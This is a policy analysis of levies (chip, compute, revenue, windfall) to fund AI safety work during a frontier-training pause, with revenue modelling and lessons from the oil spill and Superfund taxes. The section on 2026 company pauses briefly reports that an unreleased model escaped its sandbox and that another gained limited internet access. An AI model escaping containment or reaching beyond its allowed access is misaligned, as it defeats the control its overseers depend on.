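# What to Tax to Fund AI Safety Work During a Pause in Frontier Training

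## What the levy must pay for and how levies work

A training pause is a binding halt to frontier training, the training of AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones. Governments that imposed a pause would want safety research, testing and inspection to continue throughout it, and a levy on the AI industry is one way to fund that work. But a company barred from training its next model would probably buy fewer chips, use less computing and perhaps earn less than it had planned, so the levy could raise the least money in the years when the safety work depended on it.

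### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

Training sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, by running the model over large amounts of data on many specialised chips. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A training pause stops frontier training but not inference, so companies may keep using and selling their existing models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes checks that draw the same distinction. Inspectors confirm that declared chips are doing permitted work, such as inference on existing models, and not large-scale training.

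The proposed pauses would last years. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses, the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. In *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (Mint, October 2026), three Berkeley professors argue that a global pause could last a decade or more if factories switched from making chips capable of training to making chips fit only for inference.

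The measures under way in December 2026 are much weaker. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining (the longest and most expensive stage of training) for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, while smaller internal research continued. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House relies on a voluntary accord whose signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. A six-week delay hardly needs its own tax, but a five-year pause would outlast several annual budgets.

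### What the money would buy

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to fund research during a training pause. It models a laboratory that stays at its current model and so bears that model's hazard every month. If computing power does not grow and nobody learns anything in the meantime, a pause of δ months at a monthly hazard of w adds δ × w to the total risk and has no benefit. If computing power grows, a pause can reduce total risk. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of exposure during the wait and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, but a pause that begins later than month 12.8 raises risk. These figures come from one calibration, which assumes that the danger of each step in capability is proportional to the speed of development. The result for a pause without learning, which is the one relevant to funding, depends on far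 fewer assumptions.

Alignment research is the most obvious thing for the levy to fund. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology describes it in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* as the effort to make advanced systems reliably act as people intend, without harmful side effects. Evaluation, the testing of models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, would also continue, because the public would still be using existing models and some users would be looking for ways to misuse them.

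Compliance monitoring would be largely new. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* covers schemes to locate and watch a large fraction of the world's AI chips in order to find every cluster of any size. Restricting research as well as training would also require software that classifies all inference traffic for signs of forbidden research, and reviews of training data. Inference takes relatively few chips, so the classifiers would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster. Monitoring would not get easier with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that compute keeps growing even during a pause that everyone obeys, which shortens the time a secret programme would need to reach the frozen frontier.

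Security covers protecting existing models from theft, since anyone who stole a frontier model's weights would not need to train one. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters for this reason and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

### Current spending

Public funding is small. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, that Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in fiscal year 2026. That included up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models. NIST requested $73 million for 2027, including funds to expand CAISI.

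CAISI's $10 million was the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said the office needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because its exact needs could not yet be known. Annual appropriations also arrive late. On 12 November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of the bill that funds CAISI's parent department, six weeks into the fiscal year it covers.

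Britain spends more on its AI Security Institute (AISI), which has an annual budget of about £66 million according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, but Mint's figure would make it more than eight times at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026. This was part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security which, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, also pays for biosecurity and cyber defence.

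Most of the identifiable money comes from philanthropy. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running digest for people who seek or give grants, lists the following amounts. Many are best guesses, and some dollars appear twice because one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
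| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Smaller funders | about $30 million | about $50 million |
| Sum | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

If the 2026 column is even roughly right, donors alone now give more than a billion dollars a year. A pause would still need a levy, partly because so much of this money comes from one donor and partly because some of it depends on the AI industry. Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for over half of the expected total. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from a large stake in OpenAI, which might well lose value in a pause.

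Far larger sums may be coming. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) starts from an outside estimate of $370 billion in gross philanthropic assets, then asks how much donors could turn into cash, how much they would pay out each year, and what share would go to AI safety in the strict sense. Each step depends on choices that donors are free to change. Inspection is also a poor fit for charity because inspectors need legal powers. Faivre and Cen argue that credible enforcement depends on public agencies and shared infrastructure that no single company will fully fund.

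The bulletin leaves out AI companies' own safety spending, so the true total is higher. During its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. A pause might free many more people for such work, though a company that pays its own safety staff can also reassign them.

The levies have two illustrative targets, $1 billion and $10 billion a year, neither of which is based on an estimate of what a pause would cost. The lower target is 100 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation and ten times Obernolte's estimate of CAISI's needs. It would also cover about thirty-three awards the size of the $30 million in commitments that FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The higher target is more than five times the philanthropy expected in 2026 and would leave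 room for worldwide chip inspection and a much larger research programme.

### How a levy works

Suppose a government charges a levy of $100 on every advanced AI chip, and a chip sells for $30,000. The levy base is what the levy is charged on, here chips sold. The tax point is the event that makes the levy due, which might be the manufacturer's first sale or, for a chip from abroad, its import. The remitter is the firm that must file the return and pay the government, here the manufacturer or importer.

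A per-unit levy charges a fixed sum for each chip. A percentage levy charges a share of the price, and a rate of one third of one per cent would raise the same $100 from this chip. If the price changed, the per-unit levy would still collect $100, but the percentage levy would collect $50 at a price of $15,000 and $200 at $60,000.

The remitter does not necessarily bear the cost. If the manufacturer responds to the levy by raising its price to $30,070, it recovers $70 of the $100 from the buyer, a pass-through of 70 per cent. The buyer may then recover part of that $70 from its own customers. How much gets passed on depends on how badly each party needs the chip and what else it could buy, and depends little on who remits the levy.

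The levy's revenue is its rate multiplied by its base. Meeting the $1 billion target at $100 a chip would require sales of ten million chips a year. The $10 billion target would require a rate of $1,000 a chip on the same sales. If a pause halved sales, the government would have to double the rate to raise the same amount, and the higher rate might reduce sales further.

Faivre and Cen distinguish three purposes of AI taxation: to correct harmful activity by putting a price on it, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to fund regulatory capacity such as audits and enforcement. Safety work during a pause belongs under regulatory capacity, and a corrective tax is an awkward way to fund it because such a tax shrinks its own base when it succeeds. Faivre and Cen describe a tax on the AI sector as a steady source of revenue for oversight, which is plausible while the sector grows but doubtful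 during a pause.

They also warn that revenue can go to unrelated spending unless the statute reserves it. A levy for a pause would therefore need a safety fund, an account that receives the money and pays only for safety work. There is precedent in US fuel taxes, which go into the Highway Trust Fund, and in tobacco company fees, which help pay for tobacco regulation. The Asset's *taxing ai to serve public good* compares an AI tax with the gasoline tax and lists AI safety research among its possible uses.

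### Borrowed designs, four bases and four tests

Few of the AI taxes on offer in 2026 have that aim. ITEP, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, sorted the main options in August into fairer distribution, the correction of specific harms, and a public stake in AI companies. The bills and campaign plans fit the pattern:

- Senator Bernie Sanders would use a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in company stock, to set up a public wealth fund, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026).
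- A bill to tax tokens, the units of data that models process, would pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
- Tom Steyer's token tax for California would also feed a wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

One exception, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, proposes charging companies escalating penalties for non-compliance and giving the proceeds to public safety research. But penalties raise no money when companies comply, so they are an unreliable source of revenue for a fund with fixed costs.

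A levy for a pause therefore has to borrow designs meant for workers, communities or wealth funds, which don't fit it perfectly. In Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*, Representative Greg Casar defends his token tax on the ground that its revenue would rise with AI use and the layoffs that came with it. That suits a jobs programme, but a safety fund needs revenue that holds up when parts of the industry contract.

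*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many options, but four tax bases cover the main places where money changes hands. A chip levy taxes sales of advanced AI chips. A computing levy taxes chip-hours in data centres, adjusted for differences in chip performance; a chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. A revenue levy takes a share of what customers pay for AI products. A windfall levy takes a share of profit above a set normal return on invested capital. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so at present a windfall levy would fall on their suppliers and the large technology companies instead.

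Four tests apply to each tax base. The first is yield during a pause, meaning whether the levy could still raise $1 billion or $10 billion once frontier training had stopped. The second is resistance to evasion, meaning how hard it would be for a firm to hide, relabel or split up the base. The third is workability across borders. A company may design a chip in one country, run it in a second and sell the output in a third, so several governments may claim the same base or none may be able to reach it. The fourth is effect on behaviour, which includes what firms would do to reduce their bills and whether that would help or undermine the pause. It also includes the effect on governments, since a safety agency funded by a tax on AI sales has an interest in keeping those sales high.

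## How a training pause changes what can be taxed

How much a levy could raise during a training pause depends on what the pause stops. A ban on a few very large training runs would leave most of the industry's computing and nearly all of its sales unaffected, but one that extended to new data centres would eliminate most of the market for AI chips. The four levy bases would also respond to a pause at different speeds, because AI developers sign contracts for computing years ahead, while many of their customers can leave at any time.

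### Three kinds of pause

A narrow pause stops only the largest training runs, the ones that produce a new flagship model. Developers may still train smaller models and run experiments. A research pause also stops most of the computing behind model development, including experiments, trial runs and the use of AI models to do AI research. A capacity freeze combines a research pause with a ban on new data-centre capacity. Customers can keep using existing models under all three.

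A government might start with the narrow pause because inspectors can spot a huge training run more easily than a small experiment. It would have reason to broaden the pause if experiments kept producing better models. A capacity freeze would also stop the growth in computing power that *Agreements Have a Clock* warns about.

### How developers divide their computing

Final training runs account for a small share of what AI developers spend on computing for research and development (R&D). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and finances, found this at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI spends heavily on experiments because a company at the frontier has many plausible ideas to try and doesn't know which will work. In a narrow pause, it could use the idle chips for more experiments.

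These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the calculations than of spending, because they keep their chips busier than experiments do. Spending is the better guide for a levy on chip-hours, because each hour counts the same however busy the chip is.

The division between R&D and inference is harder to estimate. Estimates for OpenAI rely on press reports, which Epoch AI used in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and earlier work. Anthropic disclosed more in its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became public on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used the accounts in the prospectus to estimate a split.

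| Developer and period | R&D, including training | Inference for customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $2 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Estimate from reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Press reports; inference worked out from revenue and gross margin |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion, including free use | Company accounts, partly estimated |

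OpenAI shifted towards inference between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic moved the other way. Paying customers accounted for at most 44 per cent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent a year later, even though revenue had grown fourteenfold. Anthropic runs all its work on one pool of chips and doesn't disclose how it divides them. It also counts its staff's use of Claude, its AI model, as R&D, although that use is inference and would continue in a narrow pause.

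Accounting differences also make the comparison less reliable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing when cloud companies host its models for customers. OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent computing before 2026, so the figures for OpenAI leave out some of the inference on its models.

The largest developers also share the world's chips with many other users. Epoch AI's median estimates give OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI a combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips) at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the world total at around 20 million, but also estimates that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 per cent of the computing in operation, which implies a smaller total. On these estimates, the five developers had between 30 and 50 per cent of the world's AI computing,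 depending on which total is used.

If half to two-thirds of that went to R&D, a research pause at those five companies would idle 15 to 33 per cent of the world's chip-hours. A narrow pause would idle only 3 to 7 per cent if, for illustration, final runs took a fifth of R&D computing.

### Why chip sales swing most

Companies buy AI chips for two reasons, to enlarge the stock they have in service and to replace the chips they retire:

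purchases = stock × (growth rate + retirement rate)

Suppose companies own 100 chips and 20 of them retire within a year. Without a pause, the stock would double that year, so companies would buy 120 chips, 100 for growth and 20 to replace those retired. If a pause cuts growth to 20 per cent, they would buy 40, 20 for growth and 20 for replacement. Sales would be two-thirds lower than without the pause, but the stock would still rise to 120. A levy on chip-hours would therefore have more to tax than the year before, while a levy on chip sales would have a third of the sales its designers had planned for.

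The gap widens in the second year. Without the pause, the stock would have reached 200 and purchases 240. With the pause, a stock of 120 needs only 48 new chips, 80 per cent fewer.

The fall is smaller when compared with the previous year's purchases. If the stock had doubled from 50 to 100 in the year before the pause, companies would have bought 60 chips that year, so a drop to 40 is a fall of one third. A treasury that had budgeted on last year's receipts would therefore face a smaller shortfall than one that had relied on a forecast.

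Purchases fall by (*g* − *p*) / (*g* + *r*), where *g* is growth without a pause, *p* is growth during one and *r* is the retirement rate. The table gives the first-year fall.

| Growth without a pause | Growth drops to 20%, retirement 10% | Growth drops to 20%, retirement 20% | Growth drops to 20%, retirement 30% | Growth stops, retirement 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 43% | 38% | 71% |
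| 100% | 73% | 67% | 62% | 83% |
| 300% | 90% | 88% | 85% | 94% |

The fall is larger if growth before the pause was faster, and smaller if chips are retired faster, because retired chips are still replaced during the pause. Recent growth has been closer to the bottom row than the top. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips, the rate at which they can move data, grew 4.1 times a year. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. But the number of chips has grown more slowly than these measures, because each generation of chips is faster than the last. OpenAI's use of electrical power, a rough check on growth in the number of chips, tripled each year.

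A constant retirement rate of 20 per cent is probably too high for the early years of a pause, because a fast-growing stock consists mostly of new chips. If every chip lasts five years and the stock has doubled every year, more than half of the chips are in their first year and only about 3 per cent are in their last. If growth then stops completely, companies replace roughly 3, 6, 13, 26 and 52 of every 100 chips over the next five years. A chip levy would raise very little in the first two years, while the government was setting up its inspections, and sales would not return to their pre-pause level until the fifth year.

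Suppose that every use of AI chips would otherwise have doubled in a year, and that a research pause frees 25 of every 100 chips. The remaining uses occupied 75 chips and now need 150, so the stock has to grow by 50 per cent. Companies also have to replace the 20 per cent of chips that are retired, so they buy 70. That is 42 per cent less than they would have bought without a pause, but more than the 60 they bought the year before. If the remaining uses grew by only 60 per cent, they would need 120 chips and companies would buy 40, as in the first example. A research pause therefore pushes chip sales well below the previous year's only if growth in demand for inference slows as well.

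The same calculation for a narrow pause that frees five chips gives purchases of 110, a fall of 8 per cent. A capacity freeze leaves only the 20 replacements, a fall of 83 per cent, but that figure depends on how the law defines capacity. If the limit were in megawatts, owners could replace old chips early with more efficient ones and gain computing power within the limit. Doubling the replacement rate to 40 per cent would double sales to 40. Owners might instead keep old chips running longer because computing was scarce, and sales would fall below 20.

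Existing contracts would delay the fall in spending on computing. Anthropic links its recent growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tom's Hardware counts about $800 billion of computing deals in Anthropic's S-1. Around $475 billion of that, with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nscale, can't be cancelled unless one side defaults or the supplier fails to deliver. The largest deal that Anthropic can leave freely is with SpaceXAI, for up to $120.5 billion, which it can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A capacity freeze would reduce spending sooner than the contract totals imply, since under some contracts, including Nscale's, Anthropic pays only as new capacity arrives.

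Investors could speed up the fall. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's AI capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres for themselves and for customers, at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* showed capital spending at five of the largest technology companies on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. Leading developers plan to spend far more on infrastructure than they currently make in profit, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Spending on that scale needs lenders and shareholders who expect growth, and even a narrow pause might change their minds if it looked likely to last for years.

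### Chip-hours, product revenue and profit

A research pause would cut chip-hours on its first day, but many of the idle chips could be switched to inference. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Once an owner has spent the $38 billion, almost any work that covers the operating costs is better than leaving the chips idle.

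There also seems to be plenty of unmet demand for inference. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens was apparently growing much faster than supply, and Anthropic told investors that its customers wanted more computing than it had. Customers and free users took about a third of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026, so their use would have to triple to fill every chip. Anthropic's spending on serving paying customers rose about 2.3-fold over the previous year. At that pace, inference would fill the existing chips in roughly fifteen months, or longer if new chips kept arriving under contract. Anthropic could fill them sooner by cutting prices, which would increase receipts from a levy on chip-hours more than receipts from a levy on revenue.

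Product revenue should hold up at first, because companies could still sell their best models and customers are still finding uses for them. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a net revenue retention rate of about 900 per cent, meaning that customers who spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier now spend about $900. But Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, note that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that if demand slowed, the company would lose revenue from these customers while its commitments stayed fixed.

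Over a longer pause, cheaper rivals are the main threat to revenue. Epoch AI argues that a company whose models stopped improving would struggle to keep its advantage in the market. In June 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A narrow pause would let open-weight developers train to just short of the frontier, so within months the leading companies might have little to charge extra for. A research pause that covered open-weight developers would preserve more of the gap, so in this respect the stricter rule may protect revenue better. In a capacity freeze, scarce computing power would limit how much companies could sell but might raise the price.

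Revenue growth at the leading developers would slow somewhat even without a pause. Epoch AI expects it to fall eventually from about threefold a year to twofold, then to 50 per cent and later to 20 or 30 per cent. If tax receipts flattened in the third year of a pause, a government could not safely attribute that to the pause.

A pause could raise some companies' profits and lower others'. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, when it spent at least $5.9 billion on R&D computing. Without that expense, and with nothing else changed, it would have made an operating profit of about $5.2 billion. But Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the chips, so its profit would rise only to the extent that it used them for paid work or got out of contracts. Chip makers' profits would fall with their sales. The revenue from a windfall levy would therefore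 depend heavily on which companies held the profits when the pause began.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. This pause covered the company's internal use of its frontier models and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October.

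Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay that moved the start of pretraining from November to January, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These may be the same delay.

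Anthropic's delay resembles a narrow pause, since smaller research projects continued. OpenAI's September pause covered more research but lasted only 11 days. Neither company announced a halt to new data-centre capacity, so neither case is an example of a capacity freeze.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. Its revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent from the second quarter, according to Bloomberg figures in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Revenue had grown much faster in the second quarter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives revenue of $11.6 billion for that quarter and $16.3 billion for the half-year, which implies that revenue rose almost 150 per cent from $4.7 billion in the first quarter.

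These figures fit the prediction that existing models keep selling when training stops, but they hardly test it. Eleven days are about 12 per cent of a quarter, so if OpenAI had idled half its computing for that long, it would have lost about 6 per cent of the quarter's chip-hours. Its computing spending roughly triples every year, or grows by about a third each quarter, so a loss of that size would be hard to detect. Idling chips might not affect spending at all. Anthropic, for example, records most computing costs as capacity becomes available, whatever it then does with the chips.

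Customers also continued to get new models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, and Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A binding pause would eventually use up the supply of finished but unreleased models.

A company that pauses alone and expects to resume within weeks also has a strong reason to keep ordering chips, because its rivals are still ordering theirs. Anthropic could easily afford to do so. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, less than two weeks before the November announcement. The reason to keep ordering would be much weaker if every developer had to stop for years.

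Even if chip orders had fallen in the autumn, it would have been hard to attribute the fall to the pauses. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a global selloff in AI shares and higher borrowing costs at about the same time. Most of Anthropic's longer delay also comes after September, too late to affect the third-quarter figures.

### Direction, speed and uncertainty

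The chip figures below come from the worked examples, which assume that the stock doubles each year and that owners retire 20 per cent of it unless they change their habits. The entries for revenue and profit are judgements. "Path" means the course each tax base would have followed without a pause.

| Levy base | Pause | Direction | Speed | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Narrow | Above the year before; about 8% below path | A year or more | Medium: investors may cut orders early |
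| Chip sales | Research | From a third below the year before to slightly above it; about 40–70% below path | One to two years | High: depends on demand for inference |
| Chip sales | Capacity freeze | At least a third below the year before; at least two-thirds below path | Months | Medium: early replacement would soften the fall |
| Chip-hours | Narrow | Above the year before; about 5% below path | At once | Low |
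| Chip-hours | Research | Down 15–33%, then rising as inference fills idle chips; 25–40% below path after a year | Fall at once, recovery over a year or more | Medium |
| Chip-hours | Capacity freeze | Down 15–33%, then back to about the old level; half of path after a year | Fall at once, recovery over a year or more | Medium |
| Product revenue | Narrow | Rising at first, then weaker as open-weight models catch up | Months to years | High |
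| Product revenue | Research | Rising at first, then weaker as models age | Years | High |
| Product revenue | Capacity freeze | Limited volume, possibly higher prices | Months | High |
| Profit | Narrow | Little change | A year or more | Medium |
| Profit | Research | Up at developers that fill idle chips; down at chip makers if orders fall | A year or more | High |
| Profit | Capacity freeze | Sharply down at chip makers; perhaps up for owners of existing data centres | Months | High |

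## What the oil spill and Superfund taxes show

A levy can miss its revenue target even when no policy is shrinking the thing it taxes. The United States has long taxed oil and chemicals to pay for cleaning up pollution. The oil spill tax charged a few cents on each barrel of oil and helped build a fund of more than $9 billion. Superfund, the federal programme that cleans up toxic waste sites, draws on separate taxes on petroleum and chemicals. In fiscal 2024, the petroleum tax came fairly close to its forecast, but the chemical tax raised little more than a third of what the government had expected.

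### How the oil spill tax works

Congress created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in 1986 and began taxing oil for it in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons off Alaska. The fund pays for the federal response to a spill and compensates people who suffer losses. The government then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

The tax applies to each barrel. A refinery operator owes it when crude oil arrives at a US refinery, so at 9 cents a barrel, the operator owes $90,000 on a million barrels. The importer owes the tax on petrol and other petroleum products arriving from abroad, according to NEFI's *Oil Spill Tax To Expire December 31, 2025* (2025), a notice from a fuel trade group. The tax also applies to domestic crude used or exported without going to a US refinery. The Treasury credits the receipts to the fund.

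Refineries are a convenient place to collect the tax because there are far fewer of them than filling stations, and they have to measure the oil they buy anyway. The Treasury Department's *Airport and Airway Trust Fund*, which despite its title covers many federal trust funds, gives oil spill tax receipts of $446.9 million for fiscal 2024. At 9 cents a barrel, that is about 5 billion barrels. Raising $1 billion from the same barrels would take a rate of about 20 cents, and raising $10 billion would take about $2.

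The rate has changed several times, and Congress has let the tax lapse three times. The dates up to 2025 come from *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

| Years | Rate per barrel |
|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 5 cents |
| 1995–2005 | No tax |
| 2006–2008 | 5 cents |
| 2009–2016 | 8 cents |
| 2017–2018 | 9 cents |
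| 2019 | No tax |
| 2020–2025 | 9 cents |
| 2026 | No tax |

The tax has therefore not been in effect for about 13 of the 37 years since it began. It last expired on 31 December 2025. The IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirmed that refiners and importers would owe only the Superfund petroleum tax in 2026 unless Congress acted. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) thought Congress might reinstate the tax, because it had done so before. Congress does not appear to have done so this time. Flow Water Advocates' *Congress must reinstate the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)*, a campaign page from 2026, describes the tax as still lapsed.

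### A growing fund with small bills

Until 2008, the law suspended the oil spill tax whenever the fund's uncommitted balance exceeded $2.7 billion. Congress then repealed that rule. The fund's balance grew from $485 million at the end of fiscal 2006 to $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Treasury accounts put the 2024 figure at $9.9 billion.

During the 2019 lapse, the trade publication Argus Media called the tax the fund's main source of revenue, as quoted in PEER's *US Congress Allows Oil Spill Tax to Expire*. Interest has since become almost as important, bringing in $362 million in fiscal 2024. That was more than the fund's recent annual appropriations and, in the Treasury Department's figures, about double the $180 million that left the fund that year.

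This is why the fund can survive a lapse that costs it about $450 million a year. Its bills are small because large polluters have mostly paid for their own spills. BP and others paid about $67 billion after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. None of that counted towards the limit on what the fund may spend on one spill, which is now $1.5 billion. A spill of that size by a company that couldn't pay would strain the fund's finances much more.

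An AI safety fund would have regular bills for salaries, computing and inspections. A balance of $9.6 billion would last less than a year at the higher target of $10 billion a year, and its interest would cover only about a third of the lower target of $1 billion a year. A reserve would help in a pause, but only if the government built it up beforehand.

### The oil-sands gap

In 2011 the IRS concluded that crude made from oil sands, which are deposits of sand mixed with very heavy oil, was not subject to the oil spill tax. The tax applies to "crude oil", which the tax code defines more narrowly than the spill-response law defines oil. That law covers "oil of any kind or in any form". If a pipeline carrying oil-sands crude leaks, the fund can therefore pay for the response even though nobody paid the tax on that oil.

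The Congressional Research Service judges that such a spill would not substantially affect the fund unless the government failed to recover its costs from the company responsible. Even so, firms that handle ordinary crude pay for protection against spills by firms that contribute nothing. In 2025, fourteen years after the ruling, members of Congress introduced at least three bills to tax oil-sands crude.

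An AI levy could develop the same gap if one law defined which chips were taxed and another defined which chips inspectors had to monitor. A new type of chip might fall outside the tax definition but still be useful for secret training. The safety fund would then pay to inspect chips on which no one had paid the levy. Using one definition for both purposes would avoid this, provided that a regulator could update it without a new law.

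### Superfund's three taxes

Congress created Superfund in 1980. Polluters pay to clean up a site if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can find them and they have the money; otherwise, the trust fund pays. By 1986, three taxes financed the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025).

| Tax | What it covered | Rate in 1995 | Who paid | What happened next |
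|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | Crude oil and imported petroleum products | 9.7 cents a barrel | Refineries and importers | Returned in January 2023 at 16.4 cents, rising with inflation; no expiry date |
| Chemicals | 42 basic chemicals and imported substances made from them | $0.22 to $4.87 a ton | Manufacturers and importers | Returned in July 2022 at double the old rates; expires at the end of 2031 |
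| Corporate income | Income above $2 million a year | 0.12% | Any corporation above the threshold | Repealed in 2014 |

The corporate tax was 0.12 per cent of a company's alternative minimum taxable income, a measure of profit, above $2 million. A company with $102 million of this income owed $120,000, whether or not it had ever handled a hazardous substance. The tax had a much broader base than the other two, and it is the only one of the three that Congress has not revived.

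All three taxes expired at the end of 1995. The fund had spent the last of their receipts by the end of fiscal 2003, and general taxpayers then financed most of the programme. By the time Congress revived the chemical tax in 2021, 49 sites were waiting for money to start new construction work. EPA figures show that the agency cleared that backlog in fiscal 2022 with money from a one-off $3.5 billion grant. The long lapse in the oil spill tax did less damage because the oil spill fund had smaller bills.

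The petroleum tax was easy to restart. It falls on the same barrels as the oil spill tax, and the IRS adds the two rates together. If the oil spill tax had not expired, refiners and importers would have owed 27 cents a barrel in 2026, 18 for Superfund and 9 for oil spills.

Congress originally applied the chemical tax to 42 chemicals that manufacturers turn into many others, so that it could tax the industry near the start of the production chain. The manufacturer or importer owes the tax when it first sells or uses one of these chemicals in the United States. But a tax on the 42 alone would miss substances that foreign factories make from them and ship to the United States, so Congress extended the tax to those imports in 1986.

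An importer of one of these substances owes tax on the chemicals used to make it. Suppose a factory abroad uses half a ton of a chemical taxed at $9.74 a ton to make each ton of a substance. An importer that buys 1,000 tons owes $4.87 a ton, or $4,870. To work that out, the importer must know how much of each taxed chemical the factory uses. If the importer doesn't provide that information in time, it owes 10 per cent of the substance's value instead. At a price of $1,000 a ton, that would be $100,000, about twenty times the ordinary tax.

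Congress reinstated the tax and extended it to more imports. Officials could previously add a substance to the taxable list if taxable chemicals made up more than half of its weight or value, and Congress lowered that threshold to 20 per cent. Taft's *Reinstated Superfund Excise Tax Now in Effect, but Questions Remain*, a law firm's guide from when the new tax took effect, reports hundreds of listed substances. The IRS had published rates for some of them, but importers had to calculate the rest.

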